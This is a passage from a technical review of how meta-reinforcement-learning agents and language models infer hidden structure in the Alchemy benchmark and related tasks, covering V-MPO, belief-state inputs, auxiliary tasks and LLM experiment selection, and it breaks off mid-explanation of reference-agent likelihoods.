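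A mismatch in planning horizon can't explain V-MPO's low score either. Its training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and a 3D trial lasts 450 steps, since the agent chooses an action every four frames. A point earned one trial later counted for only about 1 percent of a point earned now. Such steep discounting would matter in a task that rewards long-term experiments, but the ideal observer ignores later trials completely and still scores 284.4. An agent that maximizes only the current trial's score still benefits from remembering what the potions did in earlier trials.

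V-MPO scored almost the same in both versions, so the difficulty of seeing and moving did not hold it back in 3D. That difficulty could still start to limit the agent's score once it knows the chemistry.

### Potion use and remaining uncertainty

When Wang and colleagues looked at the symbolic agent's episodes, the agent seemed to be dipping stones more or less at random until a high value appeared, much as the heuristic does. They checked this by counting potions. V-MPO used more than the ideal observer in the first trial. By the tenth trial, the ideal observer had reduced its potion use, but V-MPO had not.

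The ideal observer's mix of actions changed too. In the first trial, it made many dips that had no effect, which is normal when experimenting because even on a complete cube only three of the six colours can move a stone from any given corner. In later trials, it made only dips that changed a stone's value. The 3D V-MPO agent had the same mix of actions in the last trial as in the first. Potion use is only an indirect sign of learning, because unused potions earn nothing and an agent could waste a few without losing points. But an agent that had learned the chemistry would have little reason to keep making dips that do nothing.

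V-MPO may have failed to adapt because it had too little evidence or because it didn't use the evidence it had. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave the agent's actions and their results to the ideal observer, which identified the chemistries that were still possible. They took the logarithm of the number of chemistries left as the posterior entropy. It is about 17.4 bits before any evidence, when all 167,424 chemistries are possible.

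This version of posterior entropy treats all remaining chemistries as equally probable, which they aren't. For example, the 48 cubes with three preconditions are together as probable as the complete cube alone. If the evidence leaves only the complete cube and one of those 48, the measure gives 1 bit. But the odds are 48 to 1 in favor of the complete cube, so the true uncertainty is 0.14 bits. The measure can therefore make an agent's evidence seem less conclusive than it is.

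Even by this measure, V-MPO's actions effectively revealed the chemistry, so the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. V-MPO was not necessarily good at exploring, because frequent random dipping also produces a lot of evidence in a game where every result is visible.

Low posterior entropy doesn't show whether an agent failed at inference or at control. To find out, Wang and colleagues gave the symbolic agent the belief directly, and its score rose sharply. They analysed only V-MPO in this depth, so the diagnosis may not apply to IMPALA or other agents.

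### Later agents on the symbolic game

Some later agents came much closer to the ideal observer, but not all of them played the same version of Alchemy. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, used the full symbolic version. They recorded a million episodes of random actions and trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from the episode so far. Their agent chooses actions by using the transformer to simulate possible futures, concentrating on the most promising ones. The simulated results become part of the history for later predictions, so the search can account for what an action would reveal.

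With 10,000 search steps per action, the agent scored 251.5 points, which is 76 percent of the way from the heuristic's score to the ideal observer's. It needed far less training than V-MPO. Wang and colleagues report a billion training episodes for the symbolic agent, but they also report 20 billion steps, which would fill only 100 million episodes of 200 steps. Pinon and colleagues used at most a hundredth of the smaller number of episodes.

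The scores at different search depths are particularly useful for diagnosis, because the predictor was the same each time.

| Search steps per action | Points per episode | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | −48% |
| 500 | 161.8 | 12% |
| 1,250 | 207.1 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 220.5 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 229.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 251.5 | 76% |

The improvement from 79.3 to 251.5 points comes entirely from better planning. With only 100 search steps, the agent has the same learned knowledge but scores far below an agent that dips stones at random, so its problem is control. A low score in Alchemy therefore doesn't prove that inference failed, even though the game makes exploration easy. Pinon and colleagues tuned the search settings for 1,250 steps, so the scores at the other depths may understate what the same predictor could achieve.

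When a recurrent network replaced the transformer as the predictor, the part of the prediction loss that came from uncertainty about potion effects rose from 0.066 to 0.11, so the transformer was clearly better at inferring the chemistry from the history. To tell how much of the transformer's 0.066 was avoidable, we would need the loss of an exact Bayesian predictor on the same episodes.

An agent with a much smaller network scored higher still, but on a modified version of the game. *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes an LSTM combined with a memory of past dips, which a transformer searches for relevant entries. The agent, trained on a single graphics card, scored 272.9 points, or 92 percent of the distance to the ideal observer's score.

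They mainly changed how the agent sees and selects potions. In the standard game, the agent selects a potion by choosing one of twelve positions. Position 2 may contain a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next, so the same action can have different effects within an episode. In the modified game, the agent sees how many potions of each colour are left and chooses a colour. AlKhamissi and colleagues also deducted points during training for dips that had no effect, for attempts to use missing objects, and for using the same colour twice in a row on one stone.

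| Agent's setting | Score | Score without stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| Colours throughout | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Standard observations, colour actions | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Standard observations and actions | 156.3 | 156.7 |
| Standard observations, actions and memory | 158.9 | 153.4 |

Returning to the standard actions removed almost the entire advantage over the heuristic, which scored 146.1 in their tests, because the agents that chose positions hardly used their memory of past dips. The last column gives the scores of the same trained agents when nothing entered that memory. The agents that chose positions lost almost nothing, while those that chose colours had been relying on the memory and lost 72 to 104 points.

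Each dip gave the same evidence in all four settings, so V-MPO may have failed in large part because of how the standard game presents potions, rather than because chemistries are hard to reason about. An agent that chooses positions has to translate each one into a colour before it can apply what it learned in an earlier trial. V-MPO still had to choose positions when Wang and colleagues supplied the belief, and it did well, so this translation can be learned. But it may be too hard to learn at the same time as the chemistry's general rules.

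Without the deductions during training, the agent scored 236.1 points, or 65 percent of the distance. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that exploration during training was a bottleneck, which is a different problem from failing to explore within an episode. The deductions steered the agent towards more varied and useful actions while it was learning.

The remaining shortfall is mostly in episodes with missing edges. On complete cubes, the agent averaged 309.9 points and the ideal observer 313.3. The published averages imply a difference of about 14 points in the other episodes. The agent was also more likely to fall behind in the first trial than in later ones.

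AlKhamissi and colleagues shortened trials to 15 steps, which should make little difference because 15 actions are enough to use all twelve potions and deposit all three stones. They also report that the benchmark's 1,000 test episodes contain no rotated cubes, which leaves 41,856 possible chemistries. An ideal observer that allows for rotated cubes would therefore have a slightly wrong prior. This shouldn't affect its score, because every stone from a rotated cube has an intermediate size, colour or shape, so the observer can rule out rotation after seeing one stone.

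Jiang, Ke and van Hasselt (2023) simplified the game much further in *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration*. Their agent has one stone and six potions, one of each colour, and plays 20 trials of 10 steps. The potion effects and stone values are always the same, so the only hidden structure is which edges exist. This leaves 109 possibilities instead of 167,424. They trained a transformer on 88 of the cubes to estimate the probability of each edge, and tested it on 10 others. At every step, the agent samples a cube from these probabilities, finds the shortest path to the best stone and takes the first action on that path.

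It reached about 90 percent of the optimal reward within 100 steps, compared with almost 100 percent for an agent that sampled cubes from an exact belief. Some of this difference may arise because the learned belief gives each of the twelve edges a separate probability, so the agent can sample any of 4,096 combinations, most of which never occur in Alchemy. An exact belief accounts for how a single precondition removes two edges together. Jiang and colleagues also gave the network the true edges during training, whereas V-MPO had to learn from reward alone. Their result shows that a transformer can learn good inference for this smaller problem when it is trained on the right answers.

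*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) uses Alchemy's chemistries as a dataset for studying how transformers discover hidden rules. The five-step version of Alchemy by Elmoznino and colleagues, described earlier, tells the agent explicitly whether each dip had an effect. Among the later agents here, only those of Pinon and colleagues and AlKhamissi and colleagues have scores that we can compare directly with the ideal observer's 284.4, and the highest of those scores required a change to the interface.

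### Language models in Feature World

The agents discussed so far learned Alchemy's general rules over many training episodes. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tests how well general-purpose language models do without such training. Its October 2025 revision covers models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. A limited search found no Alchemy results for models released in 2026.

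The experiments began with Feature World, a much simpler game with no changing state. The model picks up objects of various colours and shapes, and one hidden feature, such as "blue" or "cube", earns a reward. The best strategy is to keep choosing objects whose colour and shape are both untested. If a blue toy earns nothing, a yellow sphere is a better next choice than a blue sphere because it tests two new features instead of one.

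Sawyer and colleagues measured how often a model found a rewarding object within the maximum number of steps an optimal player would need. With three colours and three shapes, for example, that maximum is three, because three objects can cover all six features. A player that picks objects at random, with repeats allowed, succeeds within three steps about 70 percent of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the optimal player, even with many colours. Older Gemini 1.5 models did slightly worse, and GPT-4o's performance dropped more quickly as the number of colours increased. This is good evidence that the better models can choose informative actions in a simple setting. But a player can do well in this version just by avoiding every feature that has already failed.

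That rule doesn't work in the harder version, where the reward depends on a combination of two features. If a smooth red cube earns nothing, the answer can't be "red and smooth", but it may still include red. Most models did much worse here, and GPT-4o did no better than random choice when there were more than seven colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal. Even this version lets agents repeat each action and gives immediate feedback, so keeping track of the evidence is easier than in Alchemy.

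A small test in a 3D world shows how experimenters can measure exploration and inference separately. Gemini 1.5 Pro watched a video and told a human player which object to place on a conveyor belt. Sawyer and colleagues counted the steps until a perfect reasoner could have identified the hidden feature. Gemini needed significantly fewer steps than a random player. But when Gemini then had to name the feature, it was not significantly more accurate with its own evidence than with evidence from random play. It had misread the video in 8 of 15 episodes. Once Sawyer and colleagues excluded episodes with such errors, Gemini was significantly more accurate with its own evidence. The model had therefore collected good evidence but lost part of it by misreading the video, although 15 episodes are too few for a precise estimate.

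### Language models in text Alchemy

Sawyer and colleagues then wrote a text version of symbolic Alchemy with missing edges and the usual three stones, twelve potions and ten trials. The prompt lists only two sizes, two colours and two shapes, so this version seems to have no rotated cubes. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o on ten episodes per condition and expressed each score as a fraction of the oracle's. On this scale, the random heuristic would score about 0.51 and the ideal observer 0.99, based on the averages that Wang and colleagues published.

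When the models got only the basic instructions and the full history of the episode, Gemini and, by a smaller margin, o4-mini scored significantly higher than the heuristic, but Claude and GPT-4o did not. Sawyer and colleagues contrast this with the earlier reinforcement-learning agents, which they say were not significantly better than the heuristic. But V-MPO's advantage of 9.7 points, though very small, was more than four standard errors, because Wang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 episodes. A test with ten episodes could easily miss an advantage of that size, since raw scores vary by about 50 points from one episode to another.

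None of the four models improved significantly within an episode under these conditions. Sawyer and colleagues measured improvement as the average score in the last five trials minus the score in the first, and took this as a sign that the models were not learning efficiently across trials. But they suggested that Gemini learned enough to play well during the first trial and had little room to improve.

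The reference scores support this explanation. The ideal observer scores only about 4 points below the oracle over a whole episode. Even if that entire gap came from the first trial, the ideal observer would improve by only about 0.14 on this measure. An agent that starts at the heuristic's level and learns the chemistry slowly could improve by more than 0.4. A large improvement can therefore indicate slow learning, and a small one is a bad sign only if the score is also low, as it was for Claude and GPT-4o.

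Sawyer and colleagues tried two kinds of help. The first was prior information about the rules that hold in every episode, such as the potion pairs and the highest possible value of a stone, but nothing about the current chemistry. With this information, the scores of Claude, o4-mini and GPT-4o rose sharply and Gemini's rose slightly. The second was a running summary. After each trial, the model wrote a new summary based on its previous one and the latest events, then played the next trial with only that summary and that trial's events.

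Summaries raised every model's average score, though by less than the prior information did. With summaries, every model except o4-mini improved significantly within an episode. Giving the models both summaries and prior information led to scores similar to those with prior information alone, though GPT-4o improved slightly more. Sawyer and colleagues take this to mean that the summaries helped the models work out much the same general rules that the prior information contained.

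The model writes a summary from results it has already seen, so the summary adds no new evidence and, unlike belief-state input, can contain mistakes. If the summary improves the model's play, the model must have been failing to use some of the evidence it already had, which points to an inference failure like V-MPO's. Sawyer and colleagues did not measure posterior entropy in Alchemy, so the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from better evidence in later trials.

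One of their transcripts contains such a mistake. It comes from the chemistry described earlier, in which turquoise enlarges purple stones. After the fifth trial, Gemini, which had no prior information in this episode, correctly described the effect of turquoise but wrote that pink had no effect. Pink always has the opposite effect to turquoise, so it must shrink large purple stones. An ideal observer would have concluded this from the first successful dip in turquoise. Gemini probably lost no points through the error, because large stones were more valuable in this chemistry and it had no reason to shrink one.

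In the same trial, Gemini was left with a stone worth −1 that it could not make valuable, and dipped it in a red potion to gather more evidence. Wang and colleagues' ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial, so it has no reason to prefer such experiments, even when they sacrifice no reward.

With summaries, Gemini reduced its potion use over the episode by significantly more than the other models did, but its score rose only a little. This is another reason to treat potion counts as a clue to an agent's strategy rather than a substitute for its score.

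Some errors had nothing to do with the hidden structure. In 20 to 25 percent of trials with prior information, Claude put at least one stone with a negative value into the cauldron. The game displays each stone's value, so Claude could have avoided this error without any inference. It is a control failure, and even the random heuristic never makes it. Claude still scored well in these conditions because each such stone loses only 1 or 3 points.

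In a final experiment, the chemistry changed without warning after the tenth trial of a 20-trial episode. The models wrote summaries and knew about the potion pairs and the range of values. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 dropped at first and then returned to their earlier level, while o4-mini and GPT-4o did no better than the heuristic after the change. GPT-4o had played well and improved before the change, so its success with one chemistry did not ensure that it could learn a new one in its place. Without summaries and prior information, Gemini and Claude also collapsed.

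The standard ideal observer would be the wrong reference for this experiment because it assumes that the chemistry never changes within an episode. After a change, it could see a result that is impossible under every chemistry it hasn't ruled out, and Bayes' rule would then give no posterior. A suitable reference would need a prior that allows for changes. The oracle that Sawyer and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is given the current chemistry at every point, but it can't show how quickly an agent without that information could have recovered.

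## Supplying the belief state or the true structure

V-MPO's actions in Alchemy revealed the chemistry, yet the agent scored little better than random dipping. It may have failed to work out the chemistry, or worked it out but failed to use it to score points. To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained more copies of the agent and added extra information to the copies' observations.

### Added information in the symbolic game

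Some copies received the true chemistry as a binary string and scored very close to the ideal observer. Others received the belief state as a vector indicating which chemistries were still consistent with the episode so far. They scored somewhat lower than the copies given the true chemistry, but much higher than the copies given no help. Wang and colleagues published these scores as a chart without printed values, so these comparisons are rough.

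In the symbolic game, the agent scored well when given the true chemistry and chose nearly the right sequences of potions, which rules out a serious control failure. The gain from giving it the belief state therefore points to an inference failure. Its behaviour supports this reading, because with the belief state it used clearly fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, as the ideal observer does and the unaided agent did not.

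Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' choices reflected the fixed potion pairs, using two simple models of a player. Both models keep a belief about the chemistry, look one action ahead, add up the values of the stones that would then be on the table, and favour actions with higher totals. Only one includes the pairs, so that red and green, for example, always have opposite effects. The model with the pairs fitted the ideal observer's actions better, while the model without them was a better fit for the random heuristic and unaided V-MPO. When V-MPO received the belief as input, the model with the pairs fitted its actions better.

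The fit shows that the agent used the extra input, but it doesn't prove that the agent had learned about pairs. The ideal observer uses the pairs to compute the belief, so an agent that simply follows the belief will act as if it knew them.

### Why the same help did less in 3D

Giving V-MPO the belief state or the true structure raised its score in the 3D game, but by less than in the symbolic game. Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent may have had trouble carrying out a plan, because a single dip in 3D takes a long series of movements. Or it may have had trouble connecting the extra information with the image. An agent that knows what the pink potion does to large stones still has to recognise which object on the table is pink and whether the stone in its hand is large.

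To decide between these explanations, they gave the 3D agent the symbolic game's list of stone and potion features along with the image.

| Game | Nothing added | Belief state added | True chemistry added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Near the heuristic | Much higher | Very near the ideal observer |
| 3D | Near the heuristic | Higher, but by less than in the symbolic game | Higher, but by less than in the symbolic game |
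| 3D with symbolic observations | Near the heuristic | Approaching the ideal observer | Approaching the ideal observer |

Even with the list, the agent still had to find a stone in the image, grasp it and carry it to a potion. It now did well when given the belief state or the true structure, so its difficulty had been in linking the chemistry to what it saw, not in the length of the action sequences.

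The 3D agent given the true structure still scored well below the oracle, so by the scores alone it had a control failure. The extra condition shows how broad that category is, because this agent could plan and move but could not apply a correct description to the objects in front of it. The list of features by itself did not raise the score, so clearer observations did not help V-MPO infer the chemistry.

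### What the belief input contained

Wang and colleagues describe the agent's belief input only as a vector indicating the set of chemistries consistent with the observations. Taken literally, this means the vector indicates which chemistries are possible but not how probable each one is. Those probabilities can matter because the chemistries are not equally probable even before any evidence.

The vector may also have been a summary of each component, in the 28-number code described earlier. That code has four entries for the cube's rotation, three for the directions of the stone features, three for the directions of the potion pairs, six for the assignment of pairs to axes, and twelve for the edges. A belief in this format would lose information, as an example from Alchemy shows.

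Suppose that large, blue and pointy are the valuable features, that no edges are missing and that the agent knows this. It dips a large, purple, round stone in red and nothing happens. The three equally likely explanations are that red enlarges stones, turns them purple or makes them round, since this stone was already all three. Red is worth trying on a small, blue, pointy stone, because it has a one in three chance of producing the best stone. It is useless on a large, purple, pointy stone, because it can't turn a stone blue.

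A summary by component would give red an equal chance of acting on size, colour or shape, and a one in three chance of improving the feature it acts on. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in nine for both stones. An agent could not use this summary to tell the useful dip from the useless one, although it might work out the difference from its memory of the failed dip.

The agents given the belief may have scored lower than those given the truth partly because the encoding lost connections. Even with a perfect encoding, the unavoidable loss of about 4 points would remain. The belief is also harder to learn from because it changes during the episode. The check described earlier, giving the encoded belief to a flawless planner, would show how much the encoding itself loses.

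### Learning to count what is already visible

Auxiliary tasks, like extra inputs, can change how a network represents its situation. An auxiliary task is an additional prediction that the network has to make during training. It changes the network's weights but gives the agent no extra input when it plays. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of auxiliary task.

For feature prediction, V-MPO had to output 19 counts. Thirteen concerned the stones present: how many had each size, colour and shape, and how many showed each of the four values. The other six were the numbers of potions of each colour. The training objective added the squared errors of these counts to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

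L = L_RL + 2.4 · L_stones + 0.6 · L_potions

For chemistry prediction, the network had to output the 28 entries of the true chemistry, and the loss for this task had a weight of 10. Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that the losses would influence the shared parts of the network roughly equally.

With feature prediction, the agent approached the ideal observer's score in the symbolic game without being given the belief state or the true structure. Over the trials, it used fewer potions and the remaining uncertainty about the chemistry fell. It was the only V-MPO agent in the study that showed respectable meta-learning without privileged information at test. The predicted counts added no information, because the symbolic observation already lists every stone and potion, so the benefit must have come from how the network learned to represent that list.

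The agent of AlKhamissi and colleagues did far better when it could choose potions by colour instead of by position, which suggests what may have changed. Counting potions by colour also pushes a network to represent them by colour, regardless of position. V-MPO still had to choose positions, but it may have become easier for the agent to carry over what a pink potion did in the last trial. Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that simple feature counts are learnable, useful and lead to knowledge that generalises.

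Chemistry prediction helped less, and training was slower and varied more between runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that predicting the chemistry may be as difficult as playing the game well. A network that can't yet connect dips with their results learns little from being given the right answer. Even a network that learned this task perfectly would have only a summary of the belief, because the loss treats the 28 entries separately. The best output is then a probability for each entry, which omits the connections between entries in the example with red.

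V-MPO scored highest in the 3D version when feature prediction was combined with the belief state or the true structure. Adding the symbolic list as well made little difference. This fits the earlier diagnosis, since a network that can count the pink potions in an image has learned to recognise them, so the list is no longer necessary.

When the 3D agent was given neither the belief state nor the true structure, feature prediction did not bring it to the level of the symbolic agent. This may be because an episode has 4,500 decisions in 3D and 200 steps in the symbolic game, so the informative moments are much further apart in 3D. Long action sequences did not prevent the agent from using a belief it was given, but they may have made it harder to form one.

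### An inability or a training problem

Wang and colleagues conclude that V-MPO failed to learn Alchemy's structure and to infer the hidden state, and that neither perception nor action sequencing explains its poor scores. This conclusion fits the unaided agent well, but it leaves open whether the network was incapable of the inference or training had not produced the representations it needed.

In the symbolic game, the agent came close to the ideal observer when feature prediction was added as an auxiliary task, with the same core network, observations and reward as before. The network was therefore capable of a good solution that training on reward alone had not found. The belief gain showed the step at which the agent trained on reward alone failed, and the auxiliary task gave evidence about why. A researcher who had seen only the belief gain might have concluded that V-MPO needed a larger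 memory or a built-in inference module, when a better training signal was enough.

No agent did well in 3D without being given the belief state or the true chemistry, so the cause of failure there is still unclear. The network may have lacked the capacity to infer the chemistry from such a long history, or training may again have missed a solution the network could represent.

The experiments are also narrow. Wang and colleagues applied this analysis only to V-MPO, with five to eight training runs per condition. Each symbolic experiment took about 1.4 million processor-core hours, and they tried only two or three values for each setting they tuned. The main contrasts are large enough to be credible despite these limits, but small ones, such as the difference between supplying the belief state and supplying the true structure, are less certain. They also note that V-MPO and IMPALA were designed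 for quite different tasks.

### Training a separate belief network

*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov et al., 2019) uses privileged information to train an agent to compute its own belief about the hidden task. One network reads the history of observations, actions and rewards, and learns to predict information about the task, such as a description of it. A policy network receives the first network's features along with the current observation, and learns from reward which actions to take. At test, the belief network needs only the history.

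This is the supervised learning of forecasts described earlier, with the hidden task as the target. The best possible prediction from a history is the posterior, however good or bad the policy that produced the history, as long as that policy had no access to the hidden information. The belief network can therefore learn from old episodes or those produced by a poor policy. Humplik and colleagues report that the method was very effective on standard meta-reinforcement-learning tasks and on a complex control task with sparse rewards that required long-term memory.

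Alchemy's chemistry prediction uses the same kind of information but helps only modestly, which may be because of how the agent uses the prediction. Humplik and colleagues pass the belief network's features directly to the policy. In V-MPO, the prediction is a side output, and the network may learn to produce it without using it to choose actions. Humplik and colleagues' tasks differ too much from Alchemy for a direct comparison. But Jiang and colleagues' agent, which planned directly with its predictions of Alchemy's missing edges, also did well after training on the true answers, although in a much smaller version of the game.

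### An exact belief for a language model

An experimenter can add a belief to a language model's prompt without changing the model. This avoids the main confound in Alchemy, where each condition required a newly trained agent.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) put a program between the task and the model. The program uses the task's rules to update an exact belief after every observation, then gives the model the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The belief replaces the history of actions and observations, whereas in Alchemy it was added to the agent's observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that two histories can support the same belief but differ as text, and that a language model may respond to that difference.

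They prove that a model that sees only the exact belief acts as a policy for the enlarged task in which the belief is part of the state. The theorem doesn't show that the policy is good. They point out that this setup makes it possible to evaluate how well the model acts on a given belief separately from how well it would have formed one.

Their clearest results come from the tiger problem, a standard test in planning under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives a report about where the tiger is that is right 85 percent of the time. It starts with one report, and the episode ends when it opens a door. They tested each method on the same 40 episodes using GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced.

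| What the model saw | Correct door | Average times it listened | Average discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Its own written summary of its belief | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| The exact belief | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

Without the exact belief, GPT-4o always opened a door at once. After a single report, the belief in the indicated door is 0.85, so opening it scores an average of 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5 points. Listening again is clearly better because it loses only 1 point.

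The paper doesn't give a Bayes-optimal score, but the problem is small enough to solve by working backwards. With later points discounted by 5 percent per step, as in the experiment, the optimal agent listens until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by three. It averages about 5.0 points, while an oracle earns 10, so an agent that has to listen can average at most about half the oracle's score.

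GPT-4o's play with the exact belief closely matches a simpler rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The prompt asks for this action, according to Chattopadhayay and Halder's description. At a belief of 0.85, an agent following the rule listens. After another report for the same door, the belief rises to 0.97, opening has an expected reward of 6.7 points, and the agent opens the door. This agent would choose correctly in 97 percent of episodes, listen 1.7 times on average and score about 4.5 points. The results therefore show that GPT-4o can use a stated probability to compare immediate rewards, but not that it can judge the value of information, because it could play well here without doing so.

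The comparison also provides little evidence about long histories, because the unaided model made its mistake on the first move, when it had only one report. It may have failed to weigh the chance of error against the 100-point penalty, or it may not have known how accurate the reports were. Chattopadhayay and Halder say that the fixed description names the states, actions and rewards, but they don't mention the accuracy of the reports. If the description left it out, the exact belief gave the model missing information about the task as well as an inference, and part of the gain would come from that information.

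Another reason the written summaries are hard to interpret is that their recorded belief was exactly one half throughout. Opening a door at even odds loses 45 points on average, so this belief is unlikely to have guided the model's choice. The scoring method may have failed to extract probabilities from the summaries, in which case it assigned even odds by default.

As a control, one version of the program ignored all reports, so its belief stayed at one half. GPT-4o then listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, so it was clearly responding to the probabilities it saw. In a repeat of the standard condition, however, it chose the correct door in only 21 of 25 episodes and averaged −9.2 points. With so few episodes, each wrong door changes the average by about 4 points, so the difference in listening is much better established than the difference in score.

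The other task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. Scanning a machine gave a noisy report, and the model scored points for successful attacks. The average return was −5.4 when the model had only the latest report, −2.8 when it had the exact belief, and 7.9 when it had its own summary. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and a smaller repeat gave 6.1 with the exact belief, so these results don't establish a ranking of the three conditions.

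In the network task, the exact beliefs still had about 4.5 of the original 6 bits of uncertainty on average after updating, so the model was often deciding with little knowledge of which machines were vulnerable. Poor exploration may have limited the benefit of supplying exact beliefs, because even an exact belief reflects only the evidence the agent has collected.

Chattopadhayay and Halder planned six comparison methods but ran only two because of the cost. The methods they didn't run include an agent that sees its whole history and two conventional planners that could have served as reference agents. They also skipped a planned test in which the model would see its recent history alongside the belief. The experiments therefore don't test the paper's main argument, that an exact belief is better than a history.

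### Uncertainty estimates for choosing experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did remove the history, in a task closer to real research. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets on subjects such as protein engineering and chemical reactions. Each candidate experiment was a combination of options, such as a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model picked three to ten candidates and received their recorded results. The hidden structure was the relationship between the options and the result.

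The reference agents are statistical models that predict each candidate's result and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. A separate rule determines which candidates to test. Akke and colleagues treat this reference as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that it is optimal. Their performance scale runs from 0 for random choice to 1 for the best statistical model on the dataset.

In some settings, the language models played using the task description and the history of results, with or without extended reasoning. In others, they also had a tool that ran the statistical model, ranked candidates by a rule the language model chose, and let the language model include or exclude particular options. In a final setting, they had the tool but no history. The tool's estimates resemble belief-state input, but they come from a statistical approximation with its own assumptions.

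Akke and colleagues also varied how much the models could use prior knowledge. The prompt gave the real chemical names, generic labels with chemical properties, or a disguised problem about unrelated objects such as cars and trees. Compared with the disguised version, full chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the 95 percent interval was −0.2 to 2.6 batches. On some datasets, the information made performance worse. No setting clearly beat the average statistical model across the datasets, and the tool did not reliably improve performance.

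To examine inference separately, Akke and colleagues had a smaller language model read the reasoning text and estimate how strongly the player believed that each option belonged to the best candidate. These estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the options the player then chose. Akke and colleagues also tested whether the estimated beliefs changed as a rational agent's would, which means that the agent can expect its belief to change but cannot predict the direction.

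In the noisy potion game, for example, an agent whose belief in red is 0.8 expects another dip in red to succeed with probability 0.68. Success would raise the belief to 0.94, and failure, with probability 0.32, would lower it to 0.5. The expected new belief is 0.68 · 0.94 + 0.32 · 0.5 = 0.8, the same as the current belief. If an agent's strong beliefs regularly weaken and its weak beliefs regularly strengthen, it is giving new data too much weight. The opposite pattern means that it is giving new data too little weight.

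All five models showed signs of overreacting. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Errors in reading the beliefs could also look like overreaction, since a belief read too high in one round will seem to fall in the next. Akke and colleagues corrected for such errors and checked the correction on a simulated rational agent. Before correction, the slope between this agent's beliefs and their next changes was −0.035, which falsely indicated overreaction. After correction, the slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

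A mistaken prior is another possible explanation. The property holds on average when tasks come from the agent's prior. A rational agent with overconfident expectations about chemistry would have to retreat from them when the data arrived, and the test would count this as overreaction. But the models also appeared to overreact in the disguised version, where the labels carried no chemical knowledge and changed places between runs, so mistaken chemical expectations can't be the whole explanation.

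To study exploration, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' choices:

P(x) ∝ exp(V · μ(x) + U · σ(x))

Here μ(x) is the predicted result of candidate x, and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction. Both come from one statistical model that they used for every player. V measures how strongly a player favours promising candidates, and U measures how strongly it favours uncertain ones. They then compared the reasoning text with how unusual the chosen experiments were.

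| What the model had | Preference for uncertain candidates | Link between stated and actual exploration |
|---|---|---|
| History | Lower than in any rule based on a statistical model | None on two measures, weak on a third |
| History and tool | About halfway towards the rules that seek uncertainty | Positive on all three measures |
| Tool without history | About the same as Thompson sampling | Stronger still |

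When given only the history, the models mentioned exploration in their reasoning in 92 percent of cases, but they chose experiments close to those already in the prompt. Adding an instruction to consider uncertainty did not change any measure of exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intended to explore but could not identify informative candidates. They attribute this to the data in the prompt, which the models' choices stay close to.

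Their final setting supports this, but it changed more than the history. Without a record of past choices, the models kept imposing the same restrictions through the tool, so Akke and colleagues also disabled its include and exclude options. The models could then depart less from the tool's recommendations, so some shift towards a statistical rule was to be expected. The closer link between stated and actual exploration suggests that the models' own choices changed too.

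The tool also provides more than a belief state, because it ranks candidates by a rule that may already balance reward against information. If the model explores better with the tool, it may have used the uncertainty estimates well or just accepted the tool's suggestions. A condition that showed the model the predictions and their uncertainties without the ranking would separate these possibilities.

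With the history removed, the models sampled more uncertain candidates, but their results were better on some datasets and worse on others. Staying near known good candidates is sensible when similar candidates give similar results. Without Bayes-optimal scores for these datasets, we can't tell how much, if anything, the models lost on each dataset by exploring too little.

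## Reference agents that lack one piece of causal knowledge

The experiments with V-MPO added knowledge to a failing agent. Experimenters can also leave the agent unchanged and remove knowledge from the reference agent. They build two reference agents that differ in one piece of knowledge and favour the one that assigns higher probability to the tested agent's actions. Wang and colleagues borrowed this technique from cognitive science, where researchers often use it to analyse human learning.

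### Comparing two fits

A reference agent that always takes its best action is useless for this purpose, because a single different choice would make the whole record impossible. The usual remedy is a softmax policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some chance:

π_M(a | h) = exp(β · Q_M(h, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_M(h, a′))

Here Q_M(h, a) is the value that reference agent M assigns to action a after history h. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and if β is large, the policy almost always takes the best one. The log-likelihood of a record of T actions is

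log L_M = Σ_{t=1}^{T} log π_M(a_t | h_t)

The results of the actions add no terms, because the game produces them in the same way whichever reference describes the agent.

In the original potion game, suppose an agent has just seen the red potion lower a stone's value and now has a new stone worth 1 point. One reference agent knows that the red and green potions have opposite effects, so it concludes that green will raise the stone's value to 3 points. The other treats green as an untested potion with even odds. If both consider only the current trial and β is 0.5, they predict the following choices.

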